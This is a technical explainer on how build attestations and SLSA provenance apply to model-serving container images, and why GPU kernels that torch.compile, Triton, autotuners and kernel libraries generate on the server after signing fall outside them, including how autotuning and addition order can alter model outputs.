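# Just-in-time compiled and autotuned GPU code: what build attestations miss and how provenance could cover it

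## What does a build attestation vouch for?

Organisations that run large AI models usually ship the serving software as a container image, a bundle of the program, its libraries and enough of an operating system to start them. Publishers sign these images, and some attach a build attestation, a signed statement of how a build system produced the image and from what source code. Both practices are part of supply-chain security, which protects software on its way from source code to the machine that runs it, and both apply only to files that exist at the moment of signing. Model-serving images contain compilers that generate new machine code on the server, fitted to its graphics processor (GPU) and the model, and no signature on the image covers that code. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, generates such code through a function called torch.compile, and NVIDIA's TensorRT does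 so when it prepares a model for one type of GPU. Programs called autotuners pick among several versions of the code by timing them.

Suppose an auditor has approved a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software that serves it, and now wants evidence that the data centre is running the approved computation. The weights are the simpler case, because the approved files are finished before anyone signs them. *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a tool from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. The tool signs a model's files and later verifies them against the signature and the signer's claimed identity.

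### Hash, signature, attestation, provenance

A cryptographic hash, also called a digest, is a short string that a program computes from the bytes of a file. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and with a sound algorithm such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a file's exact contents. Engineers call data identified this way an artifact. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, the industry specification for build provenance) defines an artifact as any immutable blob of data, from a single file to a whole container image.

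A signature adds information about who made a file, which a hash alone does not provide. The holder of a private key signs the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to SLSA, signing an artifact directly implies only "a single bit of metadata", and the signer and verifier have to agree beforehand what that bit means. It might mean that the release team produced the file or that the file passed its tests, and each additional meaning requires another set of keys.

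An attestation states explicitly what its signer claims about an artifact. It is a signed envelope containing a statement with two parts, a subject (the hash of the artifact) and a predicate (the claim about it). Provenance is one kind of claim, a record of where, when and how someone produced the artifact and from what inputs. The signature shows only who made the statement, which can be as detailed as its author likes.

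The word "attestation" has another meaning in hardware security, and SLSA's *Software attestations* page warns readers not to confuse the two. A remote attestation is a hardware-signed report of what a particular machine has loaded, while a build attestation describes a file, whether or not any machine ever runs it. An auditor offered "an attestation" by a supplier should ask which kind it is.

### The build model and its levels

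Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, released in November 2025, added a track for writing and reviewing source code and stayed backwards compatible with version 1.1 (SLSA, 2025). The older Build track is the relevant one for a container image.

In its model, a tenant, meaning whoever wants something built, starts a build on a build platform such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build. The tenant supplies external parameters, which are plain values like the address of a source repository and the name of a branch. The platform's control plane, a component outside the tenant's reach, interprets the parameters, fetches an initial set of dependencies, sets up an environment and starts the build inside it. The tenant's own steps then run in that environment. They can do anything, including downloading more dependencies, and they produce one or more output artifacts. At Level 2 and above, the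 control plane then issues provenance for the whole process. Source code has no special status in this model. The repository's address is an external parameter, and the commit fetched from it is a dependency, like a compiler or base image.

SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted, so the provenance has to list them and a verifier has to check them. In one of the specification's examples, a project lets whoever starts a build pass extra compiler flags, and an attacker uses a flag to override a macro and put malicious behaviour into the binary. The source and compiler are both genuine, so the attack shows up only in the parameters.

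The Build levels rank provenance by how hard it is to falsify. Level 1 requires provenance that identifies the output by its hash and describes the build process. This provenance may be incomplete and unsigned, and SLSA's *Build* overview calls it "trivial to bypass or forge", but it guards against mistakes such as a release from a commit that never reached the official repository.

At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance, which makes tampering after the build detectable. In the attack on the software-testing company Codecov, for example, the attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage bucket from which users downloaded directly. A user who checked provenance would have seen that the file did not come from the expected build.

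Level 3 addresses tampering during the build. The platform must give every build a fresh environment, keep builds from influencing one another (even within one project or through a shared cache), and keep the signing key away from the steps that the tenant controls. The provenance must also list every external parameter. Level 3 does not cover a malicious insider at the build platform, and it protects well-intentioned builds but does not stop a producer from running a careless one. A Build Environment track would go further by using hardware to measure and attest the machines that run builds, but SLSA describes it as a draft whose requirements may change significantly.

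### Checking the image of a model server

Chainguard, which sells hardened container images, publishes one for vLLM, an open-source server for large language models. According to Chainguard's *vllm-openai* page, the company's containers comply with SLSA Level 3, and each release comes with build provenance and a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists its components. To verify such an image using SLSA's recommended procedure, a customer starts with a table of trusted builders. The table lists each builder's identity, its public key, and the highest SLSA level at which the customer trusts it.

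The customer's verification tool computes the image's digest, checks the provenance's signature against the keys in the table, and confirms that the statement's subject matches the digest. A mismatch means the provenance describes a different image. The tool also confirms that the statement has the SLSA provenance type and looks up the level in the table, defaulting to Level 1.

That shows that a known platform issued a record for these exact bytes. The platform may still have built the wrong thing, since an attacker can start a build from a doctored copy of the repository and receive valid provenance for it. The tool therefore compares the record with what the customer expects of this package: the builder, the official source repository, the build type and the external parameters. SLSA advises rejecting any parameter the tool does not recognise. The customer can check dependencies the same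 way, but only those the record lists, and even Level 3 requires only a best effort to list them.

The customer now has good grounds to believe that this image was built from this source, on this platform, with these parameters. Grafana Labs' *Verify signed container images* says users of its Tempo software can similarly confirm the repository and trace an image to the exact commit and automated run that built it.

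All of this concerns origin, not quality. For example, Rancher's entry for a rival image of the same server, *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3*, marks the image as signed and gives its SHA-256 digest, but also lists one critical vulnerability and 20 of high severity. The critical one is in vLLM itself and was fixed in a later version. The signature is compatible with the vulnerability because the publisher signed the bytes it meant to sign.

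### Where the signed image stops

"Kernel" has two unrelated meanings in this field. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system. Each machine has one, every container on the machine shares it, and the GPU's driver module loads into it. A GPU kernel, called simply a kernel from here on, is a small program that runs on the GPU and performs a step such as a matrix multiplication. It either ships in the container image with PyTorch and vLLM or is created after the container starts.

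A model begins as Python code, which a GPU cannot execute. A compiler such as torch.compile extracts a graph of the array operations in the Python code and the data that flows between them. From the graph it generates kernel source, often merging several operations into one kernel to reduce memory accesses. On GPUs, much of this source is in Triton, a Python-like language with its own compiler (unrelated to NVIDIA's Triton inference server). On NVIDIA hardware, the Triton compiler translates the source into PTX, a portable intermediate code that resembles assembly language. A last step turns PTX into a GPU binary, which is machine code for one GPU architecture. NVIDIA stores this binary in a cubin file, and AMD's counterpart is an hsaco file.

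In ahead-of-time compilation, a developer runs this chain before deployment and ships the finished binary. Just-in-time (JIT) compilation leaves some or all of the chain to the machine that will use the code, which runs it when the code is needed or shortly before. One server often uses both. Hand-written Triton kernels fall between the two, because their source ships in the image but their binaries usually do not. The table shows where each form of the code is first created.

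| Form of the code | Kernel compiled ahead of time | Hand-written Triton kernel | Kernel generated by torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | none needed | none needed | on the server |
| Kernel source | before the image build | before the image build | on the server |
| Portable intermediate code | during the build | on the server | on the server |
| GPU binary | during the build | on the server | on the server |

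Everything marked "on the server" happens after signing. Red Hat prefers ahead-of-time compilation for production. Its serving image contains pre-compiled kernels such as FlashAttention and Marlin, which Red Hat compiles from source it controls, pins to fixed versions and signs as part of the image. But the publisher must predict the hardware and include a binary for each target, whereas a JIT compiler works with the chip and model actually present. Red Hat accepts JIT compilation as the right trade-off for some small kernels, but points out that every new copy of the server has to compile them again when it starts.

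Chainguard's image illustrates how close the compilers are to production. The company's minimal images typically lack even a shell, but this one includes NVIDIA's CUDA compiler, nvcc, and the general-purpose compiler GCC, configured to work together. The image's digest covers both compilers because they are files in the image. Chainguard's recommended start-up command also names a model to load and connects a directory on the host to the server's cache folder, where vLLM also keeps compiled code by default. The digest does not cover the contents of that directory.

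Sometimes the compiler is outside the image too. NVIDIA's driver, which normally belongs to the host, contains a compiler that finishes translating PTX to machine code when the image has no ready binary for the chip. An old driver cannot read PTX from a newer toolchain, which is why Chainguard warns that an older driver may cause an error saying that the server's PTX came from an unsupported toolchain. When the host's driver compiles the code, the image's provenance identifies neither the final code nor the program that produced it.

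### What SLSA leaves out

The SLSA specification excludes from its scope whether developers followed secure coding practices, so Rancher's image can have a valid signature and a critical flaw. It also excludes organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. A level applies to one artifact at a time, so a Level 3 image may contain libraries with no provenance. SLSA rates artifacts separately because, if every dependency had to reach a level first, work would have to start at the far end of the supply chain, with the least risky components.

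Another exclusion, listed under the specification's dependency threats, bears most directly on generated code: "SLSA's threat model does not explicitly model runtime dependencies." The specification instead treats each runtime dependency as a distinct artifact with its own threats, which is reasonable for ordinary software. For example, a server might download a ready-made kernel at first use from the Kernel Hub, a public collection run by the AI company Hugging Face. Red Hat objects that the downloaded file does not appear in the image's SBOM. But the file has a publisher and fixed content, so the publisher could sign it and an operator could check it like any other package.

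A JIT-compiled kernel does not fit that answer. It has no publisher or registry entry, and there is nothing to sign until the server compiles it. Treating it as a separate artifact with its own provenance is correct in principle, but today an operator who looks for that provenance will usually find none.

### Why the compiler has a hash and its output has none

An attestation identifies its subject by a digest, which can only be computed from bytes that already exist. When the build platform signs the image, the image contains the compiler but not the kernel it will later generate. The platform could hardly predict the kernel's hash either, because the binary depends on things the platform may not know: the GPU architecture, the model, the input sizes, the compiler's settings and, with autotuning, the result of a timing test on the actual chip.

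Verifying a compiler rules out some attacks, but an approved compiler can still produce unapproved code. SLSA gives the example of a compromised archiving tool that inserts a backdoor into every program it packs, and proposes verifying build tools before use. Similarly, an auditor who has checked the image can rule out that someone swapped the compiler inside it before it arrived. But in the earlier case of the malicious flag, the compiler was genuine. The compiler's hash does not show what source and settings the compiler received on the server, or whether the binary that the GPU loaded is the one it produced.

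By SLSA's definition, compiling GPU code on the server is a build, because it turns input artifacts into output artifacts. Without a record, that build is at Level 0, which provides no guarantees. The specification intends this level for development and test builds that run on the machine that made them, "such as unit tests". A production server that compiles its own kernels also runs them on the same machine, but it serves real users. SLSA can describe any artifact, so a GPU binary could have its own attestation. Because SLSA binds attestations to artifacts rather than to releases, publishers can add new ones as later builds produce new files. Somebody would have to issue the GPU binary's attestation on the server at the time of compilation, and would first need to know which files the compiler had created.

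## What code does torch.compile create after the image is signed?

vLLM is a good place to look for these files, because many operators run it and its developers have published an annotated log of a start-up. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports more than 2.5 million downloads of its container images a month and support for over 1,000 model architectures. The log comes from vLLM's *torch.compile integration*, documentation for version 0.11.1, and follows a server as it loads Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. The operator types one command that names the model. The command contains no request for compilation, since vLLM switches torch.compile on by default.

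### From Python to a graph

torch.compile works in two stages, which Govedič, Zou and colleagues, in *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, describe. The first stage is TorchDynamo, or Dynamo for short. It interprets Python bytecode, the instructions into which Python translates source code before running it. Dynamo steps through the model's code and records the operations on tensors (arrays of numbers), leaving out the ordinary Python around them. When it meets something it cannot record, such as writing a file, it normally closes the current graph, lets Python carry out the operation and begins another graph. vLLM arranges its model code so that Dynamo can capture the whole model as a single graph.

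For Llama, Dynamo starts at the model's forward function, which turns a batch of input tokens into the model's final internal output. It follows every function call into other files, and the log lists 13 of these files, ten from vLLM and three from PyTorch. In a container, all 13 normally come with the image, so the publisher's signature covers them. It does not cover the graph Dynamo generates from them or the rewritten function that unpacks the model's weights and passes them to that graph.

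The graph records the shape of every tensor. Its inputs are the token IDs, their positions and the weights. The only size that changes while the server runs is the number of tokens in the current batch. Dynamo represents that number with a symbol, so one compiled version can serve any batch size. The graph leaves out the last two steps in producing text, which are handled by other code: scoring every token in the vocabulary and choosing the next one.

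vLLM also edits the graph before the compiler generates kernels from it. In one of the examples from Govedič and colleagues, an editing step replaces two slow operations, an activation function and the rounding of its result to a lower precision, with a single kernel that does both. This raised throughput by up to 8 percent. Operators can add editing steps of their own through the start-up option `--compilation-config`, without modifying vLLM's source, and can use them to substitute one kernel for another. That makes the option much like the compiler flag in SLSA's example, except that it is absent from the image's provenance because the operator supplies it later.

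### Seventeen pieces, three programs

vLLM treats attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, separately from the rest of the model. Attention has to read stored results for earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, and their shapes are complicated. vLLM therefore wraps it in one opaque operation that Dynamo records without looking inside, and then cuts the graph at each attention operation. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers with one attention operation each, so the cuts leave 17 pieces, which the log numbers from 0 to 16.

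Piece 0 runs from the input to the first attention operation, and piece 16 runs from the last one to the output. Each of the 15 pieces between them starts after one layer's attention and ends just before the next layer's. These 15 pieces perform the same operations on tensors of the same sizes. The compiled code takes the weights as inputs, so vLLM can call one program 15 times with a different layer's weights each time. Pieces 1 and 15 therefore have the same key in the log. Pieces 0 and 16 each have their own. A model with twice as many identical layers would need no additional programs, but a model that mixes several kinds of layer would need more.

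vLLM's newer code finds these duplicates by comparing the structure of the pieces and ignoring the names inside them. If a piece matches one that the server has already compiled, vLLM stops the compiler and reuses the earlier result.

The weights stay outside the code, so the server can compile without them. Building on this, an April 2026 pull request (a proposed change to the source code) adds a command, `vllm compile`, that only fills the compile cache (zou3519, 2026). This is a step towards compiling while the weights are still loading. Because the code and weights are separate, an auditor who approves the weights learns nothing about the generated code from them, and one set of code can in principle serve several models of the same design.

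### From a graph to a GPU binary

The second stage of torch.compile, TorchInductor (or Inductor), generates the kernels. For a matrix multiplication, it chooses between generated code and an existing library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS. Inductor writes a Python file for each distinct piece of the graph. The file contains the source of the Triton kernels and a wrapper, ordinary Python that reserves memory for the results and launches the kernels in order. If the operator requests versions specialised to particular batch sizes, Inductor generates those too and may time several candidates on the GPU.

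Triton then compiles each kernel in steps and, by default, keeps the output of every step. Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) lists a JSON file of settings, two files in Triton's own intermediate forms (`.ttir` and `.ttgir`), and one (`.llir`) in the form used by LLVM, a general compiler toolkit. Later steps produce PTX and then a cubin on NVIDIA hardware, or an assembly file and then an hsaco on AMD. Triton includes its own copy of NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, which turns the PTX into a cubin, so the driver receives finished machine code on this route.

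A kernel also needs CPU code to pass its arguments to the driver. Triton has traditionally generated a short C program for this, compiled it with whatever C compiler the machine has, and stored the result as a shared library. These launcher stubs are also created after signing, and they are native machine code that runs with the server's full privileges. They are one reason a serving image may need GCC.

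vLLM's last step is to record CUDA graphs. Despite the name, a CUDA graph has little to do with the graph that Dynamo captures. It is a recorded sequence of kernel launches that the GPU can replay without waiting for the CPU to issue each one. By default vLLM makes recordings for a range of batch sizes and leaves attention out of them. The recordings introduce no new kernels, but they fix which kernels run and in what order, and they exist only in memory. A copy of the cache directory would not include them.

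### Which of the files does the server execute?

The files from a cold start, meaning one with an empty cache, fall into the following groups.

| File | Contents | Executed? |
|---|---|---|
| `transformed_code.py` | Readable copy of the function that Dynamo rewrote | No, the server runs the bytecode in memory |
| `computation_graph.py` | The captured graph, cut into pieces | No, it is there for inspection |
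| `vllm_compile_cache.py` | Index from each piece to its compiled result | No, vLLM parses it as data |
| Inductor's Python files | Triton source and the wrapper code | Yes, on the CPU |
| `.ttir`, `.ttgir`, `.llir`, `.ptx` | Intermediate forms of a kernel | Not directly |
| `.cubin` or `.hsaco` | GPU binary | Yes, on the GPU |
| `.json` | Settings for a kernel | No, Triton reads it as data |
| Launcher stub (`.so`) | Machine code that hands a kernel to the driver | Yes, on the CPU |

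Three of the files end in `.py`, but the server never runs them as Python programs. The index uses Python syntax only for readability, and the code that loads it accepts only plain values. A comment in that code warns developers against using `eval()`, a Python function that would execute the index's contents.

The wrapper files do run, but an auditor may not find them as readable text because vLLM packs the compiled results into binary files by default. To inspect the generated code, an operator has to set `compile_cache_save_format` to `unpacked` before the cold start.

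Signing only the GPU binaries would leave the wrapper unprotected. The wrapper controls which kernels are launched and which memory they receive, so someone who altered it could change the model's output without changing any cubin's hash.

### What the cache key covers

vLLM stores all this in a directory whose name is a hash, by default under `~/.cache/vllm/torch_compile_cache`. In the walk-through the directory is `1517964802/rank_0_0`, where the second part identifies the server process. A model that spans several GPUs has one such process for each, with its own subdirectory.

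In v0.11.1 the hash covers vLLM's configuration, PyTorch's compiler settings, and the source of the forward function and of every file that Dynamo traced. A change to any of these produces a new key, and the server compiles again. vLLM's developers write that "usually we can guarantee that the cache is safe to use". Govedič and colleagues report that vLLM relied on private and unstable parts of PyTorch, which led to caching problems, and that the developers had to turn the cache off for certain models.

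Even a key that covered every compiler input would not show that a stored cubin is what the compiler produced. If the cubin's contents changed, its directory would keep the same name and the key would still match. A digest identifies the compiled file itself.

The list of inputs can also be sensitive. According to vLLM's *v0.29.0* release notes, that version redacted the operator's API key and Hugging Face access token from the factors used to compute the cache key and from the start-up logs. A published record of a compilation's inputs would need a similar filter.

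Triton calculates a separate key for each kernel from the Triton version, hashes of the core compiler files, the kernel's source, the GPU architecture, compilation options and certain environment variables. The key includes the kernel's full source, so an edited kernel gets a new entry even if its name stays the same.

Triton also has a setting that bypasses this mechanism. With the environment variable `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE` set to 1, Triton first looks in a separate directory for a replacement kernel and, if it finds one, uses it and skips the cache. Red Hat presents the feature as a way to optimise kernels by hand and debug them, but it also lets anyone who controls the server's environment variables and that directory replace a kernel without changing the image or any cached file. A provenance record would have to include the setting or describe the code that the GPU loaded.

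### What a second start skips

On a second start with the same configuration, vLLM finds the directory and loads the compiled pieces from disk. In the walk-through, it bypasses Inductor completely. Dynamo still has to trace the model, because the key depends on the traced files, which aren't known until Dynamo has run.

vLLM's newer design removes that step as well. It packs the compiled function into a single file and calculates the directory's hash without the traced files. On the next start it loads the file, then checks whether any source file behind it has changed since, and compiles from scratch if one has. The check protects against stale code. It compares source files, so like the older key it does not authenticate the compiled code. vLLM calls this design ahead-of-time compilation, which invites confusion with kernels that a publisher compiles before shipping the image. By default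 vLLM still compiles on the server at start-up, and "ahead of time" only means ahead of the first request.

If the saved file fails to load, the server logs a warning and compiles the model again. This is convenient for most operators, but if an operator checked the cache before shipping it, the server would replace the checked code with newly compiled code. Setting `VLLM_FORCE_AOT_LOAD` makes the server stop with an error during start-up instead.

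### PyTorch's own caches

Underneath vLLM's directory, PyTorch keeps several caches of its own, which Ulgen describes in *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile*. One holds graphs in the form Inductor uses, and another holds graphs that combine a model's forward computation with the backward computation needed for training. A third holds Triton's output, including the cubin files. PyTorch also records which autotuning candidates were fastest and which tensor sizes varied, so that it can avoid unnecessary recompilation later.

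By default, torch.compile stores all the files it generates in the machine's temporary directory, under a name such as `/tmp/torchinductor_myusername`. A container's temporary directory usually disappears with the container, so an auditor who arrives a week later may find nothing to examine. Inductor's cache has since moved to vLLM's own directory, a change listed in the release notes for vLLM v0.20.0. The newer code sets the location for the whole process, so any later autotuning or recompilation also writes there.

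PyTorch can also bundle the caches into one portable object, the Mega-Cache. After a model has compiled and run, `save_cache_artifacts()` returns the bundle as bytes, which the operator can store in a database. On another machine, `load_cache_artifacts()` unpacks the bytes into the separate caches, and torch.compile uses them as if it had compiled everything locally. PyTorch checks that the PyTorch version, the Triton version and the GPU match between the two machines. An operator could sign the bundle like any other artifact.

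### Does compilation finish before the first request?

vLLM's documentation for v0.11.1 contains an explicit guarantee that all compilation finishes before the server answers any request, and that no request triggers more. The developers made this promise for the sake of speed, since compiling in the middle of service would block the engine and cause sudden delays. It is also valuable for provenance. If it holds, the set of generated code is complete at a known moment, and somebody could list, hash and sign the files then.

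Ordinary torch.compile can recompile a function on later calls. It attaches conditions called guards to each compiled function, for example on the shapes of the inputs, and compiles again when a call breaks one. vLLM compiles for every batch size in advance and then normally switches the guards off, so a call can no longer trigger recompilation that way. This also removes a safety check, because a function without guards runs on whatever arguments it receives, even unsuitable ones, as PyTorch's *Ahead-of-Time Compilation with torch.compile* (2026) explains.

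vLLM has changed a lot since v0.11.1, and its home page, *The High-Throughput and Memory-Efficient inference and serving engine for LLMs*, lists v0.33.0 as the latest release. For torch.compile itself, the current source supports the guarantee and partly enforces it. vLLM counts compilations and stops with an error if the count rises during the model's first trial run, when compilation should already be finished. This check covers only the trial run, but with the guards off, little remains that could make torch.compile run again.

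Triton compiles each hand-written kernel when the server first calls it, and again for each new combination of argument types and constants. To trigger this compilation early, vLLM runs two rounds of dummy work at start-up, one imitating prompt processing and the other text generation. If the dummy work misses a kernel or variant, Triton compiles it when a real request first needs it.

In spring 2026, arpera (2026), in *[Feature] Add Triton kernel JIT compilation monitor for inference*, tested a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and a large Qwen3.5 model by sending it 1,024 prompts of 8,192 random tokens each. Four more Triton kernels compiled while the server was handling requests, even though the warm-up had finished. Three did bookkeeping for the KV cache and the FlashInfer library, and the fourth was a convolution in the model itself. When arpera repeated the test on the same server,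 no further kernels compiled, because all four were already in memory. The repeat used the same workload, so it could not show whether other kinds of requests would trigger more compilation.

vLLM merged arpera's monitor on 5 May 2026. By default, the monitor logs a warning when a supported compiler produces or autotunes a kernel after warm-up. With `--jit-monitor-mode=error`, it raises an error instead. During the review, one developer asked whether compilation during service was not "quite hard to avoid in some cases", and arpera answered "Probably". The developer who asked was already fixing one such case with a change that moved the autotuning of one family of kernels from the first request to start-up (tdoublep (2026), in *[Hybrid] Warmup Mamba2 SSD kernel*).

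vLLM's developers have also begun to replace dummy work with explicit lists. In the newer code documented in vLLM's *jit warmup*, a kernel can declare which variants the server should compile during the warm-up, and v0.29.0 added a registry for such declarations. A declared list suits provenance better than a rehearsal does, because an auditor can compare it with the files on disk and see whether anything is missing or unexpected.

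In practice, the guarantee holds for torch.compile's output but not for all the code that the server generates. An operator who wants a closed set could take the inventory at the end of the warm-up and run the monitor in error mode from then on. The inventory would have to cover every server process, since each one activates the monitor separately. Even in error mode, vLLM's Triton hook runs only after the compiler has finished, so it detects new code but does not prevent its creation. The monitor covers the kernel languages Triton, CuTeDSL and TileLang, but not other compilers on the machine.

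### Code from the driver and from kernel libraries

The GPU driver is one of those compilers, and an operator who moves an older image to a new generation of chip may rely on it. NVIDIA's driver stores the machine code it produces in its own cache, by default in `.nv/ComputeCache` under the user's home directory. Neither vLLM's cache key nor its monitor accounts for this code.

Kernel libraries can also create code after the image is signed. FlashInfer provides kernels for attention and for sampling (choosing the next token), two steps that vLLM keeps out of the code it compiles with Inductor. In the forum thread *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*, a user's log shows FlashInfer trying to compile CUDA source for its sampling kernels on the user's own machine. The files were to go under `~/.cache/flashinfer/0.6.12/89`, a path that contains the library's version and the GPU's architecture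 number. The compilation failed because the machine lacked a standard CUDA header file. According to a reply, vLLM has no officially documented way to avoid this compilation. FlashInfer also has several implementations of some operations, and vLLM can have it time them during warm-up and record the fastest.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, makes a library for low-precision matrix multiplication called DeepGEMM. It also compiles its kernels when a model that uses it first launches, according to *kernel backends*, a guide from the cloud provider Vultr. This takes about five minutes for GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and later launches reuse the results. The compilation needs header files from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's collection of templates for such kernels, so those headers are inputs to the generated code, as the traced Python files are for torch.compile.

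Each of these compilers stores its output in its own location. A user of SGLang, another open-source model server, asked for all the compile caches to be put under a single directory, because several environment variables and default paths, some of them in `/tmp`, made it hard to tell where the compiled files were. The user wanted to manage disk space and reuse caches, but an auditor has the same difficulty. On a vLLM server, an inventory that covers only `~/.cache/vllm` could miss hand-written Triton kernels in `~/.triton/cache`, FlashInfer's and DeepGEMM's output, and everything that the driver compiled.

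## How does autotuning choose a kernel, and does the choice change the output?

Many kernels can carry out the same matrix multiplication, and which one is fastest depends on the chip and the sizes of the matrices in ways that are hard to predict. An autotuner therefore generates a set of candidates, runs each one on the GPU and keeps the fastest. The fastest kernel may differ from one trial to the next, so two servers that start from the same image, with the same model and the same type of GPU, can still run different kernels.

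### Timing one matrix multiplication

The walk-through of vLLM starting up includes the autotuner's log for a single matrix multiplication. The first matrix is 8 × 2,048, with one row for each token in the batch, and the second is a 2,048 × 3,072 matrix of weights. Each entry in their 8 × 3,072 product is a sum of 2,048 terms.

A Triton kernel divides the product into rectangular tiles, and the GPU runs one copy of the kernel's program for each tile. BLOCK_M and BLOCK_N are the height and width of a tile, and BLOCK_K is the number of terms the program loads and adds at a time. The winning candidate has tiles 16 rows high and 32 columns wide, so 96 tiles cover the product. There are only 8 tokens, so half of each tile is empty. Each copy adds its 2,048 terms in 16 steps of 128.

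Two more settings control how the program runs. The number of pipeline stages determines how far ahead the GPU fetches data while it calculates the current step. The number of warps, which are groups of 32 threads, determines how many threads share a tile.

Good values for one setting depend on the others. Wide tiles reuse more of the data they load, but tiles 128 columns wide would split this product among only 24 programs, too few to occupy a data-centre GPU with more than a hundred cores. These are six of the ten results in the log, and all the Triton candidates among the six have tiles 16 rows high.

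| Candidate | Time (ms) | BLOCK_N | BLOCK_K | Stages | Warps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| triton_mm_4 | 0.0130 | 32 | 128 | 5 | 2 |
| triton_mm_8 | 0.0134 | 64 | 128 | 5 | 4 |
| triton_mm_12 | 0.0148 | 128 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| cuBLAS library routine | 0.0160 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| triton_mm_3 | 0.0199 | 32 | 32 | 5 | 2 |
| triton_mm_1 | 0.0203 | 32 | 128 | 2 | 2 |

The candidate in the last row differs from the winner only in having two pipeline stages instead of five, but it takes 56 percent longer. The library routine, which the server would have called without tuning, takes 23 percent longer than the winner.

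Compiling the candidates for one multiplication at one batch size took 7.6 seconds, and timing them took another 2.0 seconds. Autotuning a whole model can take minutes, so vLLM does it only for batch sizes that the operator lists, and later starts reuse the cached result. Since the compiler has to build each candidate before it can be timed, the cache may also contain rejected GPU binaries that the server never uses.

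### How noise can pick the winner

The best two candidates are 0.0004 milliseconds apart, a difference of about 3 percent. If each measurement can be off by 2 percent in either direction, the winner's time could fall between 0.0127 and 0.0133 ms, and the runner-up's between 0.0131 and 0.0137 ms. These ranges overlap, so the runner-up would sometimes win. The library routine would need a much larger disturbance to win. One possible source is a job that starts using the GPU during tuning and slows down whichever candidate is running at the time, which the developer drisspg (2025) calls a noisy neighbour.

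Switching between the first two hardly affects speed, but it makes the server load a different cubin with a different hash. An auditor who compares the server's files with those of a second server then finds a mismatch with an innocent explanation.

TensorRT tunes in the same way when it builds an engine, its compiled form of a model. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, the builder times the available implementations of each layer, and noise from other work on the GPU or from changes in its clock speed can lead to different selections on successive builds. Two builders that share a GPU also disturb each other's measurements. The chance that at least one selection changes grows with the number of layers in which the fastest implementations are nearly tied. If a build had 50 such near ties, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of being decided differently the next time, a second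 build would have a more than 90 percent chance of differing from the first.

NVIDIA adds that the implementations order floating-point operations differently, which causes small differences in the output, and that the effect on the final result is "usually very small". Whether that is small enough depends on what the auditor wants to compare.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractions with limited precision and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order in which a program adds its terms. Many model servers calculate in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with two to three decimal digits of precision. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078).

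*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. If the program adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 because it is nearer to 1.0078 than to 1. If the program instead adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1, so both small numbers are lost. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the two orders give identical results for these numbers.

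Kernels add in different orders because they divide up sums differently. In one kernel, a single program may add all 2,048 terms of an entry. Another may use split-K, in which several programs each add a share of the terms and a last step combines their subtotals. Split-K keeps more of the GPU busy when the batch is small. The choice of tile can also change the order, because it affects which matrix instructions the kernel uses, and those may add their terms in different orders internally.

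The Triton candidates in vLLM's log keep their running totals in FP32, which makes the discrepancies much smaller. But a kernel usually rounds its totals to 16 bits before passing them on, so two almost equal totals on either side of a rounding boundary end up a full 16-bit step apart.

A fixed kernel gives the same output each time for a fixed input, so if a language model's output changes, either a kernel or the shape of its input has probably changed. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. The essay rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. The kernels that a language model needs to generate text almost never add results in order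 of arrival.

### Does a different kernel always give different numbers?

Different kernels may still add terms in the same order. The two fastest candidates in vLLM's log both take their terms in steps of 128, but they differ in how many columns a program handles and how many threads it uses. Swapping one for the other changes the hash of the GPU binary but may not change any number in the product.

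The PyTorch commit *verify determinism with inductor benchmark script* describes a test of how the autotuner's choice alone affects the output. Each model was run normally, then again with the autotuner's measurements deliberately distorted so that it would choose other kernels. The numerical results changed for two models, BertForMaskedLM and GoogleFnet, and stayed the same for a third, DistillGPT2. The third result did not surprise the developer, because adding numbers in a different order does not always change the sum. In PyTorch's deterministic mode, distorting the measurements no longer changed the results for the first two models.

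drisspg ran a similar test on FlexAttention, a PyTorch function that generates attention kernels, and forced the autotuner to choose at random. Two of the three gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust a model) then differed between runs. The main kernel's settings were the same each time, and so was the code that Inductor had generated. drisspg traced the difference to a small preparatory kernel that computes a sum, for which the autotuner had several settings to choose from. An auditor who compared only the generated source files would have missed it.

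Both tests involved training. A model server runs only the forward pass, and for that drisspg found that fixed input sizes and the compiler's default mode were enough to make runs repeatable. The more aggressive tuning mode, which PyTorch often recommends for FlexAttention, can make runs vary again.

Users of an image-generating model report in the forum thread *Inconsistent Results with torch.compile on Identical Environments and GPUs* that different machines produced identical images until they turned on torch.compile. After that, they could not get exact matches. The report is anecdotal, and the users did not establish whether autotuning was the cause.

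### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the server converts the logits into probabilities. At temperature 0, the server always chooses the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. A small change in the logits can change the text only if the top two tokens are nearly tied.

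Yuan and colleagues show such a case, in which a model ran the same prompt under two system configurations. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, and the answer continued with "know". In the second, "have" got 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, and the answer continued with "have".

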